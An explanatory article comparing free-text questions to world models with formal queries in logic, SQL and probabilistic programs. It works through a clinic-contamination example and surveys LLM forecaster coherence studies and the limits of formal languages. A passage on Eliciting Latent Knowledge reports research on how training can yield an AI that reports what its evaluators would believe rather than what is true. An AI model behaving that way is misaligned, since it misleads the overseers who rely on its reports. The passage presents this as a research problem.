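# Semantic parsing and formal query languages as alternatives to free-text questions

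## Asking a world model in words or in a formal language

Semantic parsing translates ordinary sentences into formal expressions that a machine can evaluate. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (Kamath, 2018) describes these expressions as logical forms that a computer can execute on a knowledge base, a store of facts with a fixed structure. A logical form is one kind of formal query, which is a question written in a language with an exact grammar and precise meaning. Other kinds include queries in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables, and probabilistic programs, which are code that describes a random process. Researchers have built semantic parsers since the 1960s, often so that people who could not program could query a database. The same technique can now be used to query world models, a newer kind of system.

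A world model represents how the world may be and assigns probabilities to statements about it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and gets back a probability, such as 0.05. A large language model also computes probabilities, but they measure how likely a string of words is to continue in a particular way, and a likely continuation may be false. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that an ordinary language model answers a question with what a person would say, and that people mislead each other for all kinds of reasons.

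A model meant to predict what people say can use a question's wording as evidence, since people who phrase things differently also answer differently. But when the aim is to report what is true, two wordings with the same meaning should get the same probability, and language models do not automatically meet that standard. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports experiments in which small models learned capitals from sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" and then had to complete "The capital of X:". Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, produced the right city 27% of the time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B 48%. The experimenters then repeated the training on the same sentences while shifting the models' internal state toward the one that a different form of request produces, and the scores rose to 90% and 99%. The models could evidently learn the facts but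 had trouble retrieving them from a new wording. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

The core of LawZero's proposed world model, the Scientist AI, is a component called the Predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start from a very large set of statements in natural language, "including mathematics and code", each about some determinate property of the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Every statement names a Boolean variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "Red is the best color" needs added context to qualify, such as specifying that a particular person prefers red, which is either true or false.

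A query to the Predictor is a pair (x, y), where y is the statement in question and x is the context, which the asker takes as given. The Predictor, written Q, returns a number Q(y | x) that estimates

P(y = 1 | x = 1, D).

The vertical bar means "given", and D is the training data. P begins as a broad prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence, and can favour causal explanations with short descriptions. Conditioning on D turns this prior into the Bayesian posterior. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly over so many variables, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate it. The network can answer in one pass or average over several sets of explanatory statements generated by a companion component, the Explainer.

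Most of what people write is unverified, so before training, a step called contextualization puts each record into one of two syntactic forms. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven theorems go into factual syntax. Everything else is written as a communication act, for example that a particular source stated on a particular date that the Earth is flat. That record is true even though the claim is false. When the network trains on a communication act, the Explainer has to include the bare claim among the possible explanations, so the network has to assign a probability to the claim itself. Users would then ask their questions in factual syntax, and Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues suggest in *The Scientist AI* that a public interface should accept only that form.

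The Predictor's input language is already partly formal. A marker with a fixed meaning separates "X" from "someone said X", and askers can combine statements with "not" and "and". But the words inside each statement are plain English, and how the network interprets them depends on training. Bengio and colleagues argue that paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions will together fix the meaning, because a network that misread a statement would explain the rest of the data badly. They also want what they call semantic coverage, which means that when a statement is ambiguous, the Predictor should spread its probability over the readings instead of settling confidently on the wrong one. They list this as an assumption and recommend testing it, for instance by checking whether paraphrases get the same answer. Asked in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving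 ELK*, which part of the programme might prove hard, Bengio (2025) said that the meanings of unobserved variables might drift and that he could not completely rule this out.

There is no evidence yet from a finished system to settle whether a world model should be asked questions in words or in a formal language. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale.

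### From sentence to answer

The other approach fixes the meaning of a question before computing the answer. The system generates candidate formal queries from a sentence and chooses one, and an engine runs that query against the available facts to produce the answer. Liang (2016) works through this process in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* with the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?"

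A grammar, here a set of rules that pair words with pieces of formal language, turns "prime" into the set of primes and "less than 10" into the set of numbers below 10, and then joins the two into their intersection. For the word "largest" Liang's toy grammar has a correct rule, which takes the maximum, and a nonsense rule, which takes the minimum, because an untrained system has no way to tell them apart. Two candidates result: max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)) and min(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)). Each rule has a weight, and a candidate's score is the sum of the weights of its rules. The probability of a candidate d is

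exp(score(d)) / Σ exp(score(d′)),

with the sum running over all candidates d′. If the correct rule has weight +1, the nonsense rule −1 and all others 0, the maximum gets a probability of about 0.88 and the minimum about 0.12. The system picks the maximum, and the engine returns 7. With the two weights swapped it would have returned 2, just as promptly and without any error message.

The parser learns its weights from examples. Early parsers needed sentences paired with correct logical forms, which annotators had to write. Liang describes how later parsers learn from questions paired only with answers, by shifting probability toward the candidates that compute the right answer. Suppose four candidates have probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the middle two produce the right answer. Training moves these probabilities toward 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. This makes training data easier to collect,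 since far more people can write an answer such as "7" than the logical form that computes it. However, training also rewards incorrect candidates that happen to produce the right answer.

Liang traces two ideas behind semantic parsing to formal semantics, the branch of logic and linguistics that treats sentences as formulas. The first is that symbols have a value only relative to a context, such as a database, so understanding a question is separate from knowing its answer. The second is compositionality, which means that the value of an expression follows from the values of its parts. This allows a small set of rules to cover very many sentences.

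For decades people wrote the rules for semantic parsing by hand. LUNAR, an interface to a database on moon rocks, and SHRDLU, which moved blocks in a toy world, handled fairly complex sentences, but Liang notes that such systems became increasingly hard to extend beyond their narrow domains. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, presented CHILL, a program that learned its parsing rules from sentences paired with database queries and did better than an existing hand-built system on questions about US geography. In 2005 Zettlemoyer and Collins learned probabilistic versions of categorial grammars, in which each word has a category that governs how its meaning combines with its neighbours'. *Toward Code Generation* (2021) describes these grammars as popular and powerful in the field. Neural networks then learned to map sentences straight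 to logical forms, much as they translate between languages. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) observes that large language models have reduced the role of formal representations in tasks such as translation and summarization, because the models manage without them. But *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) presents models trained on code as the broad-coverage translators that earlier semantic parsing lacked, since its mappings were brittle and tied to particular domains.

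### One question in three formal languages

Suppose a health authority keeps records on clinics and on batches of a drug, and some of the facts are uncertain. An official there asks, *Did any open clinic receive a contaminated batch?*

| Relation | What the records hold |
|---|---|
| Open(clinic) | A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.5, C for certain |
| Received(clinic, batch) | A–1, A–2, B–2; no delivery to C |
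| Contaminated(batch) | 1 with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.2 |

Take the uncertain facts to be independent of one another, and take the three recorded deliveries to be the only ones. (Whether the blank for clinic C really means that C received nothing is a separate problem.)

First-order logic is the basic textbook language for statements about objects and their relations. In it the question becomes

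∃c ∃b (Open(c) ∧ Received(c, b) ∧ Contaminated(b))

The sign ∃ means "there is at least one", and c and b are variables that stand for clinics and batches. Open, Received and Contaminated are predicates, symbols that are true or false of an object or a pair of objects. The sign ∧ means "and". The whole formula means that there is a clinic c and a batch b such that c is open, c received b, and b is contaminated. A repeated letter refers to the same object each time, so the batch that arrived must be the one that is contaminated. The language also has ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ∀ for "every".

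SQL expresses the same condition through tables:

```sql
SELECT EXISTS (
  SELECT *
  FROM Open AS o
  JOIN Received AS r ON r.clinic = o.clinic
  JOIN Contaminated AS k ON k.batch = r.batch
);
```

`FROM` names the table to start with, and `AS o` gives it a short name. Each `JOIN … ON` pairs rows from two tables when they have the same value in a column, first for the clinic and then for the batch. The asterisk stands for all columns, and `EXISTS` returns true if at least one combined row remains. The schema is the set of tables and columns that a query may use. An ordinary database either contains a row or lacks it, so it cannot record "open with probability 0.9". A probabilistic database attaches a probability to each row, and the answer is the total probability of all versions of the database in which `EXISTS` returns true.

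In a probabilistic program the uncertainty is part of the code. In a Python-like notation:

```python
open_now     = {"A": flip(0.9), "B": flip(0.5), "C": True}
contaminated = {1: flip(0.1), 2: flip(0.2)}
received     = [("A", 1), ("A", 2), ("B", 2)]

query(any(open_now[c] and contaminated[b] for (c, b) in received))
```

`flip(0.9)` is true with probability 0.9, independently of the other flips. The first two lines store one flip or fixed value for each clinic and batch, and the third lists the deliveries. `any` is true if at least one delivery joins an open clinic to a contaminated batch, and `query` requests the probability of that.

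The probability that the answer is yes is 0.262. Batch 2 is contaminated with probability 0.2, and in that case the answer is yes unless A and B are both closed, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This case contributes 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. If batch 2 is clean, the answer is yes only when batch 1 is contaminated and A is open, which adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072.

Programs of this type can also take evidence into account. If the official learns that B is open, adding the line `condition(open_now["B"])` discards every outcome in which B is closed, and the answer rises to 0.272. In Wong and colleagues' framework, a language model translates what people say into code that defines a world, conditions on observations or poses a query, and a separate inference procedure computes the probabilities.

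The Predictor in the Scientist AI design could take the clinic question in words or in a formal language. The statement y can be the whole English question recast as a statement, or a combination of smaller statements such as "Clinic A is open" and "Batch 1 is contaminated". Bengio and colleagues define the operations "not" and "and", from which "or" follows, but they include no sign for "any", so the asker would have to spell the question out delivery by delivery. Since statements may contain mathematics and code, y could also be the claim that a given formula is true.

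### Where the translation can fail

A parse error is a formal query that differs from every reasonable reading of the sentence. "Any" is a trap here, because in "any clinic can order supplies" it means "every". A system that made the same choice for the official's question would produce

∀c (Open(c) → ∃b (Received(c, b) ∧ Contaminated(b)))

or "every open clinic received a contaminated batch". Clinic C is certainly open and has no deliveries, so the computed probability is exactly 0, where the right answer is 0.262. The arithmetic is flawless. The correct query may also never reach the scoring stage: the number of candidates can grow exponentially, and Liang reports that parsers typically keep only about 200 of them while they search.

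Some questions have no correct query because the schema or the formal language can't express them. The tables above have no dates, so no query on them can determine whether a batch arrived before a clinic closed. Liang's example of a question that goes beyond first-order logic is "How many primes are less than 10?", which requires building a set and counting it. To express it, he adds constructs from the lambda calculus, a notation for functions.

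A correct query can still require too much computation to answer. The clinic example has four uncertain facts, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds, few enough to check by hand. A hundred uncertain facts give more than 10³⁰ possible worlds. Some methods can answer certain queries, but not all, without listing every world.

The intent gap, the difference between what a query asks and what the asker wanted to know, remains even when the query fits the sentence. The official presumably cares about patients. Yet a clinic that received a contaminated batch and sent it back unopened makes the answer yes, but a clinic that used up such a batch and closed last week does not count. All three translations above share this defect. Comparing them with the English sentence would not reveal it, because the sentence has the same defect.

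## What a formal query fixes and what it leaves open

A small change to the official's question about the clinics makes it ambiguous: *Did any open clinic not receive a contaminated batch?* It may ask whether some open clinic received no contaminated batch at all:

∃c (Open(c) ∧ ¬∃b (Received(c, b) ∧ Contaminated(b)))

or whether some open clinic missed at least one contaminated batch:

∃c ∃b (Open(c) ∧ Contaminated(b) ∧ ¬Received(c, b))

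Clinic C is certainly open and received nothing, so the upper formula has probability 1. The lower formula is true if either batch is contaminated, which has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. An official who gives a language model the English sentence gets one number and cannot tell which reading it belongs to. A formula, however, has a single truth condition, a rule that determines whether it is true in each possible world. The original question is true in 8 of the 16 worlds, which have a combined probability of 0.262.

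Because formal queries are compositional, the official can change one part and leave the rest alone. Replacing "open" with "closed" turns Open(c) into ¬Open(c), and the same procedure returns 0.118. Without either word it returns 0.28. Nobody has to train or test the engine on the new questions. (Some English constructions do not come apart so neatly.)

Equivalent queries also get equal answers. The official could have asked whether it is false that every batch sent to an open clinic was clean:

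¬∀c ∀b ((Open(c) ∧ Received(c, b)) → ¬Contaminated(b))

This formula is true in the same eight worlds as the original, so its probability is also 0.262. The engine only needs to evaluate each formula correctly. It does not need to determine whether they are equivalent, which no algorithm can do for every pair of first-order formulas. Equivalent formulas are therefore guaranteed the same probability, but a parser may still translate two English paraphrases into formulas that are not equivalent.

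People can inspect a query before they rely on it, and they can run it on invented data. For example, a test database might contain two open clinics and one contaminated batch that went to only one of them. The correct query returns true, while the mistaken version about "every open clinic" returns false. Experimenters can also try invented cases on a language model, but one correct answer is weaker evidence about the next case, because the model may compute that one differently. Only testing with ordinary users could show whether they would catch the mistake.

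Finally, exact computation keeps the answers to different questions consistent. The probability that two statements are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one, because every world in which both hold is a world in which each holds. The probability that an open clinic received a contaminated batch *and* clinic A is open is 0.252, just under the 0.262 for the first condition alone. The answers for open and closed clinics sum to 0.38, which exceeds the 0.28 for clinics of either kind by 0.10, the probability that both an open clinic and a closed one received a contaminated batch. These relations hold because every answer is a sum drawn from the same 16 weights. An engine that estimates each answer from a fresh random sample can violate them slightly. If the 0.2 for batch 2 is wrong, the answers that depend on it will also be wrong, though still consistent with one another.

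### How coherent language-model forecasters are

When a language model answers each question separately, no such mechanism ties the answers together. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' answers obey ten rules of probability. They built sets of logically related questions from prediction markets and news articles, and measured incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's answers. They counted a violation if it was at least as bad as giving a probability of 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. In the two question sets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule in 58% and 52% of cases, gave clearly different answers to paraphrases in 56% and 53%, and broke the rule for "and" in 24% and 23%.

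Newer models do much better on the simplest rules. In the English items of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated "A and B" as more probable than A, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. All five models did worse on dose-response items, where the probabilities should follow the order of the doses. They reversed that order in 28% to 33% of cases. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on mutually exclusive outcomes and on chains of related outcomes, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. Those outcomes belong to a single forecasting event, which probably makes them easier to keep consistent than separate questions.

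A model can still give inconsistent forecasts when asked about related events separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it to forecast related events one at a time. For an event and its complement, the squared error averaged 0.047, which corresponds to probabilities whose sum differs from 1 by about 0.22. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, it averaged 0.22, which corresponds to a difference of almost 0.5.

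The most demanding of these tests of current models concerns the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z ranges over the possible hidden states. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as the track records of news sources, and asked for the quantities on each side of the equation in separate calls. The two sides differed on average by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. All seven models were nearly exact on simple calculations when every number was stated. But when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts, the gaps for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were equivalent to about 16 and 20 points for probabilities near 50%. For both models, some of the incoherence persisted across three wordings of the question, so averaging repeated answers would not remove it. Longer reasoning made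 no detectable difference. The comparison rests on only 90 items in a single-author preprint.

Models built to output probabilities can also violate the rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested one such model, Jev. Its deviation from the negation rule was 0.064, compared with 0.122 and 0.293 for two ways of getting probabilities from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but its probabilities for the options in a three-way choice still added up to 0.14 too much. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated probabilities with a probe, which reads them from a model's internal state, and found that at most 0.206% of the pairs it tested satisfied four coherence conditions. Its tolerance of 10⁻⁸ is very strict for a neural network, though an exact engine would normally pass.

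Coherence can also be added afterwards. When Yuan and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1's answers with a nearby set that obeys the rules, all measured violations disappeared, and the Brier score, the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, improved by 2.8%. They also trained a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning as well as its answers, which improved the score by 9.3% but left some violations. Both methods need someone to specify which questions are related and how, whereas with formal queries those relations follow from the formulas.

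On simple pairs of questions, a formal engine would be only a little more consistent than the best current models. Its advantage is that it guarantees consistency across any number of related queries, including ones nobody thought to check. It does not guarantee accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase tests.

### The words inside the predicates

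Replacing the predicate Contaminated with a meaningless label such as G0034 preserves all of these gains. The formula is true in the same eight worlds, its equivalents stay equivalent, and the answer is still 0.262. Something other than the logic must therefore connect the symbol to bacteria in a vial.

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers in his own field gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then credited the programs with what the names mean in English. He called these names wishful mnemonics. His remedy was to call a procedure like UNDERSTAND G0034 instead and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

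In the clinic database, the staff who fill in the table decide which batches count as contaminated. They might count a batch if it failed a laboratory test, if it contained any impurity, or if it sat in a warm truck. Each policy would give the official a different probability for the same query. The designers could define the predicate "contaminated", for instance as a bacterial count above a stated limit in an approved test. That helps because people argue less about counts than about contamination, but "approved test" then needs its own definition.

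Some predicates are much harder to define. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. They call "harm" a vague predicate because in borderline cases people disagree about whether someone has come to harm. A formula containing Harm(x) has a clear structure, but people will still disagree about whether Harm(x) holds in those cases.

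### Connecting a predicate to a learned model

A database schema can include a table called Contaminated, but a neural network trained on delivery logs, laboratory reports and patient records has no such table. It may have learned a great deal about contamination, but that information is spread across the numbers in its internal state, and someone has to work out which pattern in them, if any, corresponds to the predicate.

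Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK, 2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief fools the cameras, the predicted footage may look normal even though the system's internal state might reflect the theft. The developers want to train a "reporter" that uses the internal state to answer whether the diamond is still there, but they can grade its answers only when they can check the truth themselves. In those cases, a reporter that translates the internal state faithfully gets the same grades as one that predicts what a human watching the footage would believe.

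The predicate Contaminated has the same weakness. Suppose engineers train a component to read it from the network, using batches that a laboratory has tested. If the laboratory was right about all of those batches, a component that tracks contamination and one that tracks what the laboratory would report fit the training data equally well. The two components give different answers on batches that the laboratory gets wrong, which are the ones the official most needs to know about. A formal query built on the second component would compute an exact and coherent probability that an open clinic received a batch the laboratory would report as contaminated, rather than one that is contaminated.

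Christiano, Cotra and Xu also worried that a learned model might divide up the world differently from people. A network could track temperatures, bacterial growth and doses without drawing any line at which a batch becomes contaminated. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) set this difficulty aside by assuming that every variable has a unique name and that every question picks out one of those names. They still prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the training feedback is always correct. The system may instead learn to simulate whoever evaluates it. They say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. The theorem does not establish how often training would fail to produce an honest system in practice.

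### Formal specifications, natural-language variables and mixtures

Dalrymple and colleagues accept the burden of formalization because they want guarantees. They propose combining a mathematical world model, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well an AI system meets the specification relative to the model. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence because testers may miss serious failures. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The guarantee can then account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound can weaken quickly, falling to about 0.37 after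 a thousand steps when ε = 0.001.

They do not require a formal definition for every word. Their scale of specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want. Level 2 is natural language interpreted by a black-box AI system. At level 4, the top of the specification is in logic, while neural networks supply the meaning of concepts that are hard to define by hand. This design has the structural advantages of a formal query, but the problem of connecting predicates remains inside the neural components.

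Bengio and colleagues start from natural language because, they argue, it can express every known scientific model when combined with mathematics and code. They also expect the Predictor to find unseen statements easier to interpret because sentences combine familiar words. The Predictor would accept a sentence about a new topic straight away, whereas a database designer has to add a predicate before anyone can ask about it.

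Bengio and colleagues argue, partly on grounds of economy, that the training data will fix what each statement means. The same words name a hidden fact and appear in people's claims about it, so the shortest way to encode both is with one shared meaning. A secret second meaning would need extra description, which the data would have to justify. This argument is most convincing where errors have observable effects. If patients fall ill after receiving batches that the laboratory passed, the data support a distinction between contamination and laboratory reports, but if nobody falls ill and nobody retests the batches, there is little evidence to separate the two. Bengio and colleagues concede that ELK is "not fully resolved", since a network could hold beliefs that it never expresses as statements.

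They also give up exactness. They write that in practice the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution, though training is meant to penalize inconsistencies. They also note that the equivalence of two programs can be subtle, and that the Predictor has to learn it. Submitting a formula to the Predictor would therefore remove the structural ambiguity of the English question, but the answer would still be a neural network's estimate, with no guarantee that equivalent formulas receive equal answers.

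The two positions are compatible, and Bengio is an author of both papers. A program could query the Predictor for the probabilities of simple statements, such as "Clinic A is open", and combine them by exact computation. It would also have to query how the statements depend on one another, and the number of such queries can grow very quickly. For example, suppose batch 1 can be contaminated only when batch 2 is, perhaps because both came from the same faulty tank. Their separate probabilities can remain 0.1 and 0.2, but the answer to the official's question drops from 0.262 to 0.19.

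Potash's experiment gives some idea of how well this combination would work with today's language models. He computed P(X) from each model's own answers about the parts and compared the result with its direct answer. The computed figure was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, and it reduced the average error slightly for only three of the seven models. But when the two figures disagreed sharply, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when they agreed. Combining the parts was therefore useful for finding answers that needed checking, though it was a poor way to correct them.

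## Sentences that resist translation into logic and SQL

The official's question about contaminated batches is easy to express in first-order logic, but many ordinary questions are not. For some, logicians have proved that a given formal language has no sentence with the right truth condition. Others can be expressed in a richer language that is harder to compute with, and a few very common kinds of sentence have no agreed analysis.

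### "Most", "one another" and chains of any length

Suppose the official asks, *Did most open clinics receive a contaminated batch?* First-order logic can express "at least four clinics" by requiring four different clinics, so it can handle "most" for a fixed list of seven. But it has no formula for "most" that works for databases of every size.

Formulas whose only quantifiers are ∃ and ∀ cannot express "most clinics received a contaminated batch." Each quantifier brings in one more object, so a formula with three nested quantifiers can compare at most three objects at a time. Suppose two databases each list one batch, which is contaminated, and several clinics, all open. In the first, four clinics received the batch and three did not. In the second, three did and three did not, so only in the first did most clinics receive it. But if someone picks up to three objects, one after another,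 from either database, the other always has objects with the same properties and relations to match them. No formula with three nested quantifiers can be true of one database and false of the other. The same argument works for n nested quantifiers if n + 1 clinics received the batch in one database, n received it in the other, and n did not receive it in each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* notes that even a new sign for "more than half of all objects" would not be enough to express "most". "Every open clinic reordered" can be restated as a claim about all objects, that each one reordered if it is an open clinic. The same approach fails for "most open clinics reordered". With three open clinics and a hundred batches, more than half of all objects meet the condition "if it is an open clinic, it reordered" even when no clinic reordered, because anything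 that isn't an open clinic, including every batch, meets it automatically.

SQL can count, which solves the problem:

```sql
SELECT 2 * COUNT(DISTINCT o.clinic) > (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Open)
FROM Open AS o
JOIN Received AS r ON r.clinic = o.clinic
JOIN Contaminated AS k ON k.batch = r.batch;
```

`COUNT(DISTINCT o.clinic)` counts each clinic once, however many contaminated batches it received, and the query returns true if twice that number exceeds the number of open clinics. With the uncertain records from the earlier example, the probability that it returns true is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09. Clinic C is always open and received nothing, so A and B must both be open and both have a contaminated batch, which requires batch 2 to be contaminated.

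Some sentences about numbers do not look like it. The logician George Boolos pointed out that "For every A there is a B" means that there are at least as many Bs as As. A parser could easily translate "For every contaminated batch there is a replacement" as

∀x (Contaminated(x) → ∃y Replacement(y))

which is true when a hundred contaminated batches share a single replacement.

Boolos (1984), in *To Be is to be a Value of a Variable*, collected sentences that go beyond first-order logic because of their plurals. The best known is "Some critics admire only one another". It means that there is a collection of critics whose members admire nobody outside it, and none of whom admires himself. In symbols, with A for "admires":

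∃X (∃x Xx ∧ ∀x ∀y ((Xx ∧ Axy) → (x ≠ y ∧ Xy)))

The capital X stands for a collection of objects, where first-order variables stand only for single objects. Languages with such variables are called second-order.

Boolos gives a proof by David Kaplan that no first-order formula is equivalent to this second-order one. Kaplan replaces "x admires y" with "x is 0, or x is y + 1". The formula is then true only if there is a non-empty collection of numbers that leaves out 0 and contains the predecessor of each of its members. No such collection exists among the ordinary whole numbers, because counting down from any member eventually reaches 0. "Nonstandard" number systems satisfy exactly the same first-order sentences as the ordinary numbers but contain extra elements beyond all of them. Counting down from an extra element never reaches 0, so the extra elements form a suitable collection. The second-order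 formula is therefore false in the ordinary system and true in the nonstandard ones, so it can't be equivalent to any first-order formula.

A translator can miss a plural reading without noticing. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a first-order formula for "Some of Fiorecchio's men entered the building unaccompanied by anyone else". It requires one of the men to have entered with nobody from outside the gang. Boolos points out that the sentence can also mean that some of the men entered with nobody but one another. If one man came in with only another gang member, who was also accompanied by a stranger, Quine's formula is true and the group reading is false. A parser that can produce only first-order formulas would have to answer yes here.

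These proofs concern formulas, and deciding that a sentence means the same as a formula requires a judgement about English. Jon Barwise gave "The richer the country, the more powerful is one of its officials" as an example of a sentence that first-order logic cannot express. Boolos took it to mean that the richer of any two countries has an official more powerful than any official of the other, and wrote a first-order formula for that. Even the formula about the critics is open to doubt, since one critic who admires nobody is enough to make it true.

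On a finite database, a computer can check the critics formula without trying every collection. For each critic, it can gather everyone that critic admires, directly or through others, and check that nobody in the group admires himself. This requires following chains of admiration of unknown length, which basic SQL cannot do.

Libkin's *Expressive Power of SQL* illustrates the problem with flights. One join finds pairs of cities with one stop between them, and two joins find pairs with two stops, but no fixed number of joins covers every possible route. The official would face the same problem when using a table of transfers between clinics to find out whether stock from one clinic could have reached another. Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1979 that relational algebra, the core of SQL without counting and arithmetic, cannot express such questions. Libkin notes that this proof does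 not settle the matter for SQL, which can do things relational algebra cannot, such as compare the sizes of two tables.

His own proof covers SQL with any arithmetic and any functions for counting and averaging. It shows that whether a pair of objects belongs in a query's answer depends only on the records within a fixed distance, called the radius, of the two objects. The radius can be large, but it does not grow with the database. Suppose a hundred clinics form a chain in which each passes stock to the next, and a query has a radius of 13. For clinics 30 and 70, the result depends only on the 27 clinics centered on each, and these two stretches look alike. The query must therefore give the same result for (30, 70) and (70, 30), although stock can travel only from 30 to 70.

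The theorem assumes that queries cannot put names or other non-numerical values in order, for instance alphabetically. Without that assumption, proving such limits would mean solving deep open problems in complexity theory. In practice the matter is settled, because the SQL3 standard added recursion:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE Reach(source, target) AS (
  SELECT source, target FROM Transfer
  UNION
  SELECT p.source, t.target
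  FROM Reach AS p
  JOIN Transfer AS t ON t.source = p.target
)
SELECT * FROM Reach;
```

The query begins with the direct transfers and extends each route by one step at a time until no new pairs appear.

### Beliefs, possibilities and groups

Each of these gaps has a remedy, and some formal languages, such as CycL, the language of the Cyc project, can express much more. First-order logic is less expressive, but it has a complete proof system, which can generate every valid sentence, and any first-order sentence with an infinite model also has a countable one. Lindström's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, shows that no more expressive logic in a broad class has both properties. This limit matters little for an engine that only checks a query against a finite table, but it matters more for a system that has to derive new facts. Questions about beliefs, possibilities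 and groups raise further difficulties.

"The inspector thinks batch 2 is contaminated" is hard to translate if the inspector does not know that batch 2 is the one that arrived on Friday. First-order logic and SQL treat two names for one object as interchangeable. If a table Suspects contains the row (inspector, 2), a query that checks whether she suspects the Friday batch will look up its number, find the row and return yes. That answer is correct if the person running the query wants to know which batch the inspector has doubts about, but wrong if they want to know whether she would hold back the Friday delivery.

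The designers could store her belief as a piece of text, "batch 2 is contaminated", which prevents the substitution. It also blocks inferences that people take for granted. If the stored text is "batches 1 and 2 are contaminated", nothing follows about batch 2 alone until someone adds a rule. (The communication acts in the Scientist AI design similarly record what a source stated, which leaves open what the source believed.)

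The usual alternative in logic is to represent her belief as the set of possible worlds that fit everything she believes. She then thinks that batch 2 is contaminated if it is contaminated in all of them. This handles the Friday batch correctly, because in some of those worlds another batch arrived on Friday. But it implies that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs, including theorems she has never heard of. It also takes a lot of computation. The clinic example has 16 possible worlds, so 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets of worlds could represent what she believes. A world model that is uncertain about both the clinics and her beliefs has 16 × 65,535 combinations to consider, or about a million, even with only one inspector and no degrees of belief.

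Words such as "might", "could" and "may" also refer to sets of worlds, and which set depends on the kind of possibility meant. "Clinic A might have received a contaminated batch" is about what the records leave open, and a probabilistic database can treat it as the claim that the probability is above zero (it is 0.28). "Clinic C could have received batch 2" may be about what would have happened if a truck had taken another road, which the delivery table does not cover. "Clinic C may keep batch 2" is usually about permission. Modal logics have operators for all of these, but adding them can make reasoning harder. An algorithm can decide which sentences are valid in the part of first-order logic where every predicate applies to one object at a time, but Saul Kripke proved in 1962 that adding "possibly" and "necessarily" makes this problem undecidable.

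Plurals are hard to represent when several objects act together. "Three clinics ordered 500 vials" can mean 1,500 vials in three orders or 500 in a joint order. To represent joint orders in general, the formal language has to treat groups as objects. Three clinics form 7 possible groups, and thirty clinics form more than a billion. Database designers usually avoid this problem by giving each order a number and listing the clinics that placed it in a second table, so the database stores only groups that have ordered something. However, this works only for the kinds of joint action the designers anticipated.

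### Generics, and questions that ask why or how

"Clinics reorder on Mondays" is a generic, a general statement with no word such as "all" or "most". One clinic that reorders on Tuesdays does not make the sentence false, so it does not mean "all clinics". Generics do not simply mean "most" either, because people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although only a small share of mosquitoes do, and they reject "Books are paperbacks" even if most books are. Some theories explain generics by what is normal and others by what is probable. A rule can also make a generic true. If the supplier accepts orders only on Mondays, "Clinics reorder on Mondays" may be true before any clinic has ordered anything.

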